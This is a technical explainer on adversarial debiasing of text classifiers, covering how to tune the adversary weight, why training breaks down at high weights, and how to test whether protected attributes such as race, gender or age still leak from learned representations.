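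Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, prove a general version of this limit. On COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset, they estimate that accuracy can't exceed 69.5% under exact equalized odds, or 80.1% without it. Both figures are upper limits, so their difference isn't the accuracy a real classifier would lose. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) gives a stronger result that, for some noisy data, no predictor can satisfy even equal opportunity and still have non-trivial accuracy.

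Raising λ also cannot make a useful classifier satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds if base rates differ between groups. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds then reaches parity only when its true and false positive rates are equal, which means its predictions don't help distinguish the classes. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines this conflict.

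Most classifiers fall short of these limits, which leaves room to improve fairness and accuracy together. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, points to cases where researchers improved both by collecting more data or accounting for bias in the data they had. An adversary does neither, but it can still raise accuracy if the classifier relies on a skew in its training data that is absent where people use the classifier, such as Moji's artificial link between dialect and sentiment.

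### Reusing a representation for new tasks

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) show in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that the demographic parity guaranteed by an h independent of Z carries over to new tasks but not to new populations. For any classifier that gives some people a positive label and others a negative one, they construct a population split evenly between two groups, where everyone in one group gets the positive label and everyone in the other gets the negative label, a parity gap of 100 points.

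Real populations are rarely that extreme, but the proof rules out any guarantee that ignores who the classifier will be used on. Lechner and colleagues give the example of a bank branch with 80 applicants from one group and 37 from another, when the training set had 10,000 and 20,000. Parity could fail at the branch if its applicants differed from the people in the training set in other ways, but the change in group sizes alone would not break it, because parity compares rates within each group.

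Changing the task can cause problems for equalized odds, even if the population stays the same. Lechner and colleagues consider two tasks whose labels are neither identical nor exact opposites, with base rates that differ between groups in at least one task. They prove that no representation can allow perfect predictions on both tasks and also guarantee equalized odds for every classifier built on it.

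For example, suppose 50% of group A's messages and 20% of group B's are complaints. In each group, half of the complaints and half of the other messages mention a delivery. If h allows perfect detection of complaints, someone could use the complaint detector to predict which messages mention a delivery. Among messages that do, it would flag 50% of group A's and 20% of group B's, which violates equalized odds for the delivery task.

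The theorem covers every possible classifier, including one designed to discriminate, which nobody who wanted accurate predictions would build. A perfect delivery detector using the same h would satisfy equalized odds. The theorem is therefore compatible with the experiment by Madras and colleagues, in which training against an adversary that read h and Y made predictions on ten new tasks fairer on average. Even with that improvement, an engineer would have to measure the gaps again for each new task.

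## What happens to accuracy and fairness as the weight is raised?

In theory, raising the adversary weight λ reduces leakage, and it also reduces accuracy if the protected attribute helps predict the label. Experiments on text do not consistently follow this pattern. Adding an adversary raised accuracy in one study of tweets and lowered it in another, and a higher weight sometimes increased leakage.

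### Why accuracy can rise

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, tested different values of λ on Moji. They froze a pretrained network, trained two layers on top of it, and averaged ten runs at each value. As λ rose from 0.01 to about 1, accuracy rose for tweets in both African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE), and the gaps between the two dialects in true positive and true negative rates narrowed. From about λ = 16, the classifier became more biased again.

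For their main comparison they used λ = 0.8, which they picked mainly for its accuracy on the development set. The results are averages with standard deviations:

| | No adversary | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.6 ± 0.1% | 74.3 ± 0.4% |
| TPR gap | 31.8 ± 0.3 points | 13.0 ± 3.8 points |
| True negative rate gap | 48.4 ± 0.3 points | 28.6 ± 3.6 points |

The gain in accuracy depends on the makeup of the test set. Happy AAE and sad SAE tweets make up 80% of the training set but only half of the test set, which has equal numbers of all four combinations of sentiment and dialect. An adversary that weakens the classifier's reliance on dialect can therefore raise test accuracy.

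The published figures imply how accurate the classifiers were on each kind of tweet, assuming that both gaps run in the direction of the training pattern:

| | No adversary | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets that fit the pattern | 91.6% | 84.6% |
| Tweets that go against it | 51.5% | 63.9% |
| Half of each (the real test set) | 71.6% | 74.3% |
| 80% fitting, 20% against | 83.6% | 80.5% |

The last row gives the same two classifiers' estimated scores on data as skewed as the training set. On such data, the adversary would lower accuracy by about 3 points instead of raising it by nearly 3.

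This is close to what Elazar and Goldberg found on tweets with the same 80/20 skew, where accuracy fell from 79.5% without an adversary to 76.8% with one. They say that they balanced the attacker's data, but not whether the tweets used to measure task accuracy kept the skew. Those tweets almost certainly did, because accuracy without an adversary was 12 points higher than on balanced data, and a skew in the training set alone would have lowered it.

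The relevant accuracy figure depends on where people will use the classifier. If happy and sad tweets are equally common in both dialects, the balanced test set gives the better estimate, and the adversary improves accuracy. If the link between dialect and sentiment carries over to real use, so does the loss in accuracy. With the accuracies in the table, the adversary raises overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 64% of tweets fit the pattern.

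### Leakage does not fall steadily

Elazar and Goldberg tried five other weights besides their default of 1, and measured leakage instead of gaps. In this table, leakage is the attacker's accuracy in predicting race, minus the 50% expected from guessing:

| λ | Accuracy, balanced data | Leakage, balanced data | Accuracy, skewed data | Leakage, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 67.4% | 14.5 | 79.5% | 23.5 |
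| 0.5 | 63.9% | 6.8 | 75.0% | 15.5 |
| 1 | 64.7% | 6.0 | 76.8% | 10.6 |
| 1.5 | 64.9% | 7.4 | 71.2% | 18.2 |
| 2 | 64.2% | 7.3 | 73.0% | 12.1 |
| 3 | 65.8% | 10.2 | 71.5% | 12.0 |
| 5 | 50.0% | – | 50.0% | – |

On balanced data, an adversary with λ = 0.5 cut leakage by more than half, but raising the weight further brought almost no improvement, and leakage was higher at λ = 3 than at 0.5. Accuracy fell at every weight. This fits the explanation above, since dialect offered no shortcut in the balanced data and ignoring it therefore did not help the classifier. On skewed data, λ = 1 gave higher accuracy and lower leakage than any other weight.

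Much of the variation is probably noise from training. Sampling error is far too small to explain a jump from 10.6 to 18.2 and back to 12.1, since the standard error of the attacker's accuracy on 10,000 development tweets is only about half a point. But results can also differ between runs with the same weight. Han and colleagues' TPR gap had a standard deviation of 3.8 points over ten runs at λ = 0.8. Elazar and Goldberg report one figure per setting, with no measure of spread, so their sweep can't show that λ = 1.5 is really worse than λ = 1.

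The best weight also varied between tasks. When the task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, gender leakage was lowest at λ = 1.5, where it fell from 10.1 to 4.9 points and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 75.6%. Age leakage was lowest at λ = 5, where it fell from 9.4 to 3.2 points, but accuracy fell from 74.7% to 69.0%. At λ = 0.5, age leakage was 4.8 points and accuracy was 73.1%, a trade-off many engineers would prefer.

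Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) found a smoother trend in a newer experiment, reported in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*. They trained the language model RoBERTa to label social media posts as normal, offensive or hateful. Their adversary predicted which group a post was about, rather than who wrote it. They measured how well the words that most influenced the classifier matched the words human annotators had marked as evidence, and compared this match across groups.

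| λ | Accuracy | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76.1% | 0.048 |
| 0.3 | 76.2% | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 76.3% | 0.030 |
| 1 | 75.8% | 0.024 |

The gap in explanations halved as the weight rose, but that doesn't show that the classifier's decisions became fairer. Accuracy barely changed. Talukdar and colleagues recommend a weight of 0.3 to 0.5, but the differences in accuracy are too small to establish where it peaks. Their appendix gives different macro-F1 scores (F1 averaged over the three labels) for the same sweep, with a larger fall between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.

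### Why training breaks down at high weights

At λ = 5, Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment classifier never did better than guessing. Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, followed the same procedure and also found that adversarial training broke down when λ was above 5. They attribute the breakdown to the adversary's cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit and so dominates the encoder's training at high weights.

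When λ is large, the encoder can gain as much by making the adversary slightly worse than chance as by learning the task. A classifier that guesses between two equally common labels has a task loss of 0.693, so the encoder can gain at most 0.693 by learning the task. At λ = 5, it gains the same amount by raising the adversary's loss from 0.693 to 0.832, which only requires the adversary's probability for the correct group to fall from 50% to 43.5% on every text. At λ = 1, the probability would have to fall to 25%.

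The adversary also learns, so any gain the encoder makes against it is short-lived. But the encoder can keep adjusting to the adversary instead of learning the task. Elazar and Goldberg found that large weights delayed learning by many epochs, even when the classifier eventually recovered. When they added together the losses of ten adversaries at λ = 1, the classifier couldn't learn the task at all.

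Colombo and colleagues instead minimised an estimate of the mutual information between the representation and the attribute. For two equally common groups, the true mutual information can't exceed 0.693 nats. As λ increased, their training did not break down in the same way. Training the encoder to push the adversary's output toward 50% also removes the reward for making the adversary confidently wrong.

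The weight at which training fails depends heavily on the setting. Elazar and Goldberg's classifiers for gender and age still trained at λ = 5. Adversarial training broke down at λ = 0.01 when Colombo and colleagues tried to remove restaurant category, which had five values, from a model that generates reviews.

Han and colleagues could use much larger weights on Moji, perhaps partly because of their optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Elazar and Goldberg used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which takes larger steps when λ enlarges the gradient. Han and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each parameter's steps according to the size of its recent gradients. Adam can stop a large λ from causing huge steps, but the adversarial term can still outweigh the task loss in the encoder's training.

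The reason bias increased again above λ = 16 is less clear. The encoder may have changed faster than the adversary could adapt, since the adversary's learning rate was ten times lower than the main model's. The encoder could then have raised the adversary's loss by making it confidently wrong, which would leave the two dialects easy to tell apart. Repeating the sweep with a higher learning rate for the adversary would test this explanation.

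### Making training more stable

Zhang and colleagues call their version of adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy" and warn that it diverges quickly with poor settings. They raised their weight α in proportion to √t, where t is the training step, and shrank the classifier's step size in proportion to 1/t.

These two changes work together. Suppose the gradients stay the same size, and ignore the rescaling that Adam applies. The task's contribution to each step then shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but the adversary's shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t:

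| Training step | Weight α | Relative step size | Task's contribution | Adversary's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The adversary's influence therefore grows relative to the task's, while the overall step size shrinks. This suits Zhang and colleagues' small logistic regression, but a large text encoder might stop learning too early if its step size fell this fast.

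Ganin and Lempitsky's schedule is gentler, but the engineer still has to choose a final weight. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) notes that if the weight is too small, the model mostly minimises its prediction error and isn't effectively debiased.

Another option is to adjust the weight λ according to measured fairness. In *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), the training program calculates the ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions after each epoch. It then changes λ in proportion to the gap between this ratio and its target, keeping λ between 0.1 and 1. For example, with a target of 0.8, a measured ratio of 0.6 and an adjustment rate of 0.5, λ would rise by 0.1.

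This saves the engineer from guessing a single weight, but they still have to choose the target and the adjustment rate. The ratio measures demographic parity, so an engineer who wants equal opportunity would have to use the TPR gap instead. Measuring the gap on texts outside the training set would also be safer, because a classifier can look fairer on examples it has memorised.

Separate learning rates let the engineer control how well the adversary keeps up with the encoder. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), the adversary's learning rate is 0.0005 and the encoder's is 0.0001. Han and colleagues used a slower adversary on Moji, with a rate of 0.000003 against 0.00003 for the main model. A faster adversary makes more sense in theory, because the guarantees described earlier assume the best possible adversary, but no ratio seems to suit every model. *Benchmarking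 Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which compared methods mostly on images, found that the choice of optimizer also consistently affected the trade-off between fairness and performance.

Before comparing weights, an engineer should check that the adversary can learn. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports such a check for software that predicts whether students will answer their next question correctly. At λ = 1, the adversary's loss was within 0.005 of what it would have been without any information about the student. This could mean that the encoder had hidden the attribute or that the adversary was broken. At λ = 0.1, the loss for one model fell to 0.666, below the no-information level of 0.692, so its adversary could learn when the encoder was trained less strongly to hide the attribute. Another model's adversary learned nothing even at this weight,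 so the check was inconclusive for that model.

The no-information level also depends on group sizes. For one attribute in that study, it was only 0.536 because one group was much larger than the other.

### Comparing the trained models

After training models at several weights, an engineer can narrow them down with a Pareto plot, which has accuracy on one axis and fairness on the other. The engineer keeps only the models that no other model matches or beats on both. In Elazar and Goldberg's skewed sweep, with low leakage in place of fairness, only the model without an adversary and the model with λ = 1 would remain. All the others are less accurate and leakier than the model with λ = 1.

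The plot does not determine which remaining model to use. One rule is to set an accuracy allowance and pick the fairest model within it. In their 2022 paper on equal opportunity, Han and colleagues searched weights from 0.001 to 1,000 and tried an allowance of 10 percentage points as well as the 5 points described earlier. For the ordinary adversary on Moji, the test results were:

| Allowance | Accuracy | Fairness |
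|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 68.1 ± 10.1% | 92.9 ± 4.1% |
| 10 points | 62.5 ± 11.6% | 93.2 ± 6.3% |

With the larger allowance, accuracy was 5.5 points lower and fairness only 0.3 points higher. Collapsed runs could explain this, and may also explain the spread in the first row. Two runs that gave every tweet the same label, plus three with about 70.8% accuracy and 88.7% fairness, would give almost exactly the averages and spreads in the second row. If this happened, the rule selected a weight at which two runs in five failed, because the failed runs counted as perfectly fair. The three working classifiers would have been less fair than a typical one under the smaller allowance.

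Averages over seeds can therefore hide failures, so an engineer should look at each run. *A Novel Information-Theoretic Objective to Disentangle Representations for Fair Classification* (2023) also describes adversarial methods as generally sensitive to their starting conditions.

Choosing the lowest gap also favours lucky results. If an engineer compares 30 weights on the same development set, the chosen model's measured gap will often be smaller than its true gap. This may have happened with another of Han and colleagues' adversarial methods. Its test fairness was 95.9% with the 5-point allowance but 95.7% with the 10-point allowance, even though the larger allowance left more models to choose from.

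### What the distance to the optimum assumes

Another common rule is to choose the model with the smallest distance to the optimum (DTO), which combines the two scores into one number. If both are percentages and the ideal is 100% on each, then

DTO = √((100 − accuracy)² + (100 − fairness)²)

where fairness is 100 minus the root-mean-square TPR gap. Shen and colleagues report these results for Moji from their fairlib toolkit:

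| | Accuracy | Fairness | Calculation | DTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 72.30 | 61.19 | √(27.70² + 38.81²) | 47.68 |
| Ordinary adversary | 75.64 | 89.33 | √(24.36² + 10.67²) | 26.59 |

A lower DTO is better, so adding the adversary is a large improvement. A classifier that gave every tweet the same label would have a DTO of 50, only slightly worse than the classifier without an adversary.

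*Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) points out that DTO assumes users have no preference between performance and fairness. But the formula gives more weight to whichever score is further from 100. For the classifier without an adversary, a one-point gain in fairness lowers DTO about 1.4 times as much as a one-point gain in accuracy. For the classifier with an adversary, accuracy counts about 2.3 times as much as fairness. These ratios come from the geometry of the formula, not from a judgment about how much harm an unfair decision does.

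The choice of ideal also matters. Accuracy on Moji can't get close to 100% because many of the tweets are ambiguous, but a classifier can reach 100% fairness by ignoring the text. Shen and colleagues describe the ideal as the highest achievable performance and fairness, although they use 100% for both when scoring Moji.

The choice of ideal can change which method has the better DTO. A more elaborate method in fairlib, with several adversaries that also see the true label, reached 75.02% accuracy and 90.87% fairness. Its DTO is 26.60, almost the same as the ordinary adversary's 26.59. If the ideal were 76% accuracy and 91% fairness, roughly the best that any method in the comparison achieved, the elaborate method's DTO would be 0.99 and the ordinary adversary's 1.71.

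Han and colleagues tested how much the selection rule matters on Bias in Bios, with groups defined by both gender and economic status. They compared four debiasing methods under seven rules, including lowest DTO, highest accuracy, highest fairness and several allowances. Each method was best under at least one rule. For the ordinary adversary alone, the DTO of the chosen model ranged from 39.0 to 49.4 depending on the rule. They recommend comparing methods by the area under the whole trade-off curve, or under the part with acceptable accuracy and fairness. The comparison then doesn't rely on one selected model, but an engineer still has to pick a weight before deploying a classifier.

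### A tuning procedure

The evidence supports a procedure along these lines:

1. **Decide what counts as success before training.** Choose the fairness measure, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, and the mix of texts that the classifier will face. Measure accuracy separately for each combination of task label and group, so that it is possible to estimate overall accuracy for other mixes.
2. **Check that the development set is large enough.** If the true positive rate is about 75%, the standard error of a TPR gap is about 1.4 points with 2,000 texts from each group in that class, and about 6 points with 100. With only 100, most differences between neighbouring weights will be noise.
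3. **Tune the classifier without an adversary.** Train it with at least five random seeds. Otherwise an improvement from better settings may look like a benefit of the adversary.
4. **Test the adversary at a low weight, such as 0.1.** Its loss should fall below the level expected from knowing only how common each group is. If it does not, try a higher learning rate or a larger adversary. If a fresh attacker can't predict the attribute from the original encoder either, there may be little to remove.
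5. **Try weights on a logarithmic scale.** The values 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 are a reasonable start, with five seeds each. At the 0.56 hours per run that Han and colleagues reported for Moji in 2022, these 35 runs would take about 20 GPU hours. Fine-tuning a whole language model would take longer.
6. **Plot every run, not only the averages.** Reject a weight if any of its runs ends up close to guessing, or change the schedule and learning rates and try again. Then test more weights around the best ones.
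7. **Pick the fairest weight within the accuracy allowance.** If several are within the margin of error, prefer the one with the smallest spread between seeds. DTO can help to compare them, but only if its trade-off between accuracy and fairness is acceptable for the application.
8. **Retrain with new seeds and measure the result once on a separate test set.** Report the gap for each class and the spread between runs. If the purpose includes hiding the attribute, train a fresh attacker as well, because the adversary's own score can be close to chance while the attribute is still recoverable.

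## Does the protected attribute disappear from the representation?

Adversarial training usually does not remove the protected attribute from the representation h. In most experiments on text, it makes the attribute harder to predict, but a new classifier trained on the finished representation still does better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg gave the best-known demonstration in 2018. A reply the following year questioned how much of their result would hold for new people.

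### What a fresh attacker recovers

Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders for two tasks, labelling tweets as happy or sad and predicting whether a tweet had mentioned another user. The protected attribute was race in tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection, and gender or age in PAN16. Each training set had at least 160,000 tweets, balanced so that guessing the task label or the protected group would be right half the time.

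Elazar and Goldberg then froze each encoder and trained an attacker to predict the protected attribute from its output. The attacker had the same design as the adversary, with one hidden layer of 300 units, and trained on the same tweets. They call this the worst case for the attacker, because the encoder had learned to hide the attribute in these tweets.

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Attacker's lead over the adversary | Task accuracy, before and after |
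|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 5.0 points | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 9.2 points | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 8.0 points | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 6.9 points | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Judged by the adversary's accuracy, training had succeeded. In the sentiment model, the adversary was right about race 49.0% of the time after 50 passes through the data. The attacker was right 56.0% of the time, about 12 standard errors above chance on 10,000 development tweets. (The table counts an adversary at 49% as one point better than chance, since reversing its answers would make it right 51% of the time.)

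Adversarial training removed 59% of the attacker's advantage over guessing for race in the sentiment model and 39% in the mention model, but only 22% for age and 16% for gender. The 56.0% figure probably understates the leakage on new text, because the attacker identified race 59.7% of the time on 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training.

### Why the adversary's accuracy is misleading

The adversary and the attacker have the same design, so the gap between them must come from how they train. Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018) point out in *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* that the adversary's training examples keep changing because the encoder that produces them is still learning. The attacker starts after the encoder has stopped changing and can train on the same vectors for as long as necessary.

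Suppose h is 1 for every text from group A and −1 for every text from group B, and the encoder keeps swapping the two values, as in the oscillation described earlier. The adversary can then alternate between always right and always wrong. Averaged over training, it is right half the time, but a fresh attacker could identify every text's group at any moment.

The adversary's accuracy in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments stayed near 50% instead of swinging between extremes. With hundreds of numbers in h, an encoder can produce that steadier result by moving group information from the features the adversary currently relies on to others. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a retrained adversary similarly recovered topics that the encoder appeared to have hidden.

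### Where the information remains

Elazar and Goldberg tested several possible causes, including overfitting. The encoder might have learned to hide the attribute in its training tweets but not in new ones. They trained attackers on 90% of the encoder's training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. If overfitting were the cause, the attackers' accuracy would have been near 50%. Instead, it was 62.2% for race in the sentiment model, 64.3% for race in the mention model, 58.1% for gender and 59.7% for age, so the encoder had not removed the attribute even from the tweets it trained on.

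The next test separated the two parts of the encoder. Its embeddings assign a list of 300 numbers to each word, and its LSTM combines these lists into h. Elazar and Goldberg took one sentiment encoder trained without an adversary and one trained against five adversaries, exchanged their parts, and trained new attackers to predict race:

| | Ordinary embeddings | Adversarially trained embeddings |
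|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Adversarially trained LSTM | 59.3% | 54.8% |

They concluded that the LSTM was the main source of leakage. Replacing the ordinary LSTM lowered the attacker's accuracy by 5.2 or 13.0 points, depending on the embeddings. Replacing the embeddings lowered it by 4.5 points in one case and raised it by 3.3 in the other. These figures are rough because the mixed encoders combine parts that never trained together. With new task heads, though, both mixed encoders still predicted sentiment within about three points of the originals. If the conclusion is right, hiding words that reveal the group would not be enough, because the way words combine also reveals it.

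For some tweets, attackers consistently predicted the author's race. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment with ten random seeds and found 776 development tweets for which at least nine of the ten attackers were correct. If each attacker had been right 56% of the time and their errors had been independent, there would have been only about 270 such tweets. Many of the 776 contain dialect spellings or grammar, such as a missing "to" or possessive "'s". Others mention subjects such as homework or getting a tan.

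The words in these reliably identified tweets were also significantly rarer than the words in tweets that split the attackers evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that the encoder has few chances to adjust a rare word's embedding, so the word keeps its association with one group. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because dialect spellings tend to be both rare and distinctive. Rare words would therefore be more revealing even if the encoder had seen each of them often. Repeating tweets with rare words during adversarial training would be a better test.

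### Does the leakage extend to new people?

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the attackers had learned peculiarities of one dataset. It distinguishes three kinds of correlation between text and attribute. A phrase like "as a mother" indicates gender almost everywhere. A word like "bling" might suggest one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films. Other features correlate with the attribute only by chance in a particular sample.

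To find out which kind the attackers used, Barrett and colleagues repeated the gender and age experiments. They trained attackers on PAN16 and then applied them, without retraining, to text from other sources. All the test sets were balanced, so chance accuracy is 50%.

| Test set | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out PAN16 tweets | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
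| New tweets by 100 authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Crowdflower tweets | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

On data from outside PAN16, most of the attackers did little better than chance, even when the encoder had been trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leakage came from accidental correlations and would not bias decisions about new people. They also showed 28 volunteers the tweets from which the attackers had most confidently identified the author's gender. The volunteers' guesses did not differ significantly between male and female authors.

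PAN16 has only a few hundred authors, so successfully predicting gender from an encoder's representations of more tweets in the same collection can't show that the encoder reveals the gender of people in general.

The conclusion that the leakage was accidental is harder to accept. An attacker trained on tweets may fail on hotel reviews because the encoder's output looks different for reviews, even if that output still contains information about gender. A new attacker trained on labelled reviews might succeed, but Barrett and colleagues report only transferred attackers. Two of their results after adversarial training are also noticeably above chance, at 55.1% for age on blogs and 52.6% for gender on the 100 new authors. The second comes from 49,600 tweets and would be about 11 standard errors above chance if the tweets were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because tweets by the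 same person are not independent, but the result does not clearly show an absence of leakage.

The held-out PAN16 tweets are evidence against the simplest form of the argument. Barrett and colleagues chose tweets by people who did not appear in the training set, so the attackers can't have succeeded by recognising individuals. But the PAN16 data in these experiments averaged roughly 390 tweets per person. At that rate, the 10,000 held-out tweets would come from about 25 people, and a few unusual writers could account for a result of 53% or 54%.

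Barrett and colleagues' reply does not test race, where Elazar and Goldberg's original evidence was strongest. The tweets used for race come from a collection with 2.8 million users, and the attacker did better on unseen tweets than on the development set. Elazar and Goldberg's evidence establishes leakage throughout that collection for race, or more precisely dialect, but only within PAN16 for gender and age. Barrett and colleagues say their results do not contradict the finding that adversarial training sometimes fails to remove an attribute.

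### Larger adversaries and more of them

A weak adversary is one possible reason for the leakage. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), a study that does not use text, offers limited adversary capacity as part of the explanation for a similar failure. Elazar and Goldberg had already tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units, and groups of adversaries that started from different random parameters. The attacker always had 300 units. The table shows how far its accuracy exceeded 50%, with race predicted from the sentiment model and gender and age from the mention models:

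| Adversaries | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 300 units | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| One, 500 units | 6.7 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| One, 1,000 units | 7.1 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| One, 2,000 units | 8.1 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| One, 5,000 units | 6.2 | 5.6 | 10.2 |
| One, 8,000 units | 7.1 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| Two, 300 units each | 7.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Three, 300 units each | 6.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Five, 300 units each | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

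Making the adversary larger helped with gender, gave mixed results for age and did not help with race, so limited capacity can't be the whole explanation. Five adversaries reduced leakage more than one did for all three attributes, bringing the attacker's accuracy on race down to 54.8%, but they also lowered task accuracy by 0.9 to 2.4 points. When 80% of the tweets in each sentiment class came from one dialect, five adversaries reduced race leakage from 10.6 points to 8.6, but two raised it to 20.8 and three to 17.9. These are single figures without error bars, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Adding hidden layers to the adversary, using dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and combining the more successful changes brought no further improvement.

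Elazar and Goldberg summed the adversaries' losses, so adding adversaries also increased the total weight of the adversarial loss in training the encoder. With five adversaries, the sentiment classifier stayed at chance for the first five epochs and then began to learn. With ten, it never learned. Averaging the losses would have shown whether the benefit came from having several adversaries or from the extra weight.

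Han and colleagues did average the losses in their 2021 experiments on Moji. They found that plain ensembles tend to collapse into copies of one adversary, since all the members have the same design, data and training method and differ only in their starting parameters. Their remedy was a penalty on adversaries that respond to the same features:

L_diff = λ_diff × Σ ‖H_iᵀH_j‖², summed over all pairs i ≠ j

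H_i holds the hidden-layer outputs of adversary i, with one row for each text in the batch. To compare a hidden unit in one adversary with one in another, the formula multiplies their outputs for each text, adds up the products and squares the sum. Suppose each adversary has one hidden unit and the batch has two texts. If both units output 1 for the first text and −1 for the second, the sum is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, which adds 4 to the penalty. If the second adversary's unit outputs 1 for both texts instead, the sum is 0 and there is no penalty. Vectors whose products sum to zero are called orthogonal.

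The results, averaged over ten runs, include the accuracy of a linear attacker that predicted dialect from h:

| | Task accuracy | TPR gap | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 85.6% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 84.3% |
| Three plain adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 points | 85.3% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 84.5% |

The plain ensemble was hardly better than a single adversary. Adding the diversity penalty cut the TPR gap from 12.0 to 8.4 points, a difference of nearly three standard errors. Using five or eight adversaries instead of three made little difference. Han and colleagues note that the adversaries can reduce the penalty by shrinking all their hidden outputs as well as by becoming more diverse, so the penalty may have helped partly by keeping those outputs small.

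None of these versions hid the dialect. The attacker's accuracy stayed near 85%, although the gap in decisions fell by almost three quarters. Han and colleagues blame the frozen network underneath their trainable layers, because a linear attacker could identify the dialect from that network's output 92.1% of the time. They argue that the adversary must be able to change the whole encoder. That may help, but the frozen network doesn't fully explain the result, because null-space projection reduced the attacker's accuracy to 66.6% using the same network's output, with task accuracy of 68.5%. The trainable layers could therefore have hidden much more than they did.

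### Transformer encoders

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, give similar results. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021), Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues trained the transformer BERT together with a small "scrubber" network placed between the encoder and the task head. Both learned to make the adversary uncertain. On eight datasets, including Blodgett and colleagues' tweets, PAN16 and Bias in Bios, fresh attackers did little better than guessing. The paper also proves that, under idealised assumptions similar to Zhang and colleagues', the attribute does not leak.

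Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found a much less favourable result in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, which compared their own removal method with earlier ones, including the scrubber, on fine-tuned BERT. They used several nonlinear classifiers to predict the protected attribute from each representation and reported the highest accuracy. Even with the best of the earlier methods, this accuracy was 12 points above chance for race in a mention task, 13 for race in a sentiment task and 14 for gender in Bias in Bios, so the scrubber must have leaked at least as much.

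Stronger attackers are the most likely reason for the disagreement. Picking the best of several attackers inflates the result slightly, but not by 12 points with thousands of texts. Akbari and colleagues may also have tuned the scrubber less carefully than its developers did, since they were promoting a competing method.

Attackers can score near chance on a large language model after adversarial training, but this result can be narrow and temporary. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used gradient reversal on Llama-3.1-8B while training it to write hospital summaries. The adversary predicted a patient's recorded race from the vector for the last token (roughly, the last word) of the input. With five equally common groups, chance was 20%. At λ = 0.02, after 1,200 steps, a linear attacker scored 20.3% and a neural network 20.6%. But the attackers had scored only 23.0%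 and 21.9% on a model trained without the adversary, so there was little leakage to remove from that vector.

A linear attacker could still identify race correctly about 32% of the time from the average of the vectors for all the input tokens. When Liu and colleagues trained an adversary directly on that average, they could lower the accuracy only to 30.8%. The success on the last token was gone after another 800 training steps, when the two attackers scored 22.7% and 22.8%, about the same as without an adversary.

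### How to test for leakage

These experiments suggest the following procedure for checking a finished encoder.

1. Test the vector that someone will store, share or build on. A result for the last token says nothing reliable about an average over tokens, or about another layer.

2. Choose the version of the encoder on validation data, then freeze it. Leakage can return with further training, so an engineer who trains the encoder again has to repeat the test.

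3. Train new attackers from several random starting points, and ignore the adversary's score. Coavoux and colleagues warn that failure by a single attacker is not sufficient evidence that a representation is safe.

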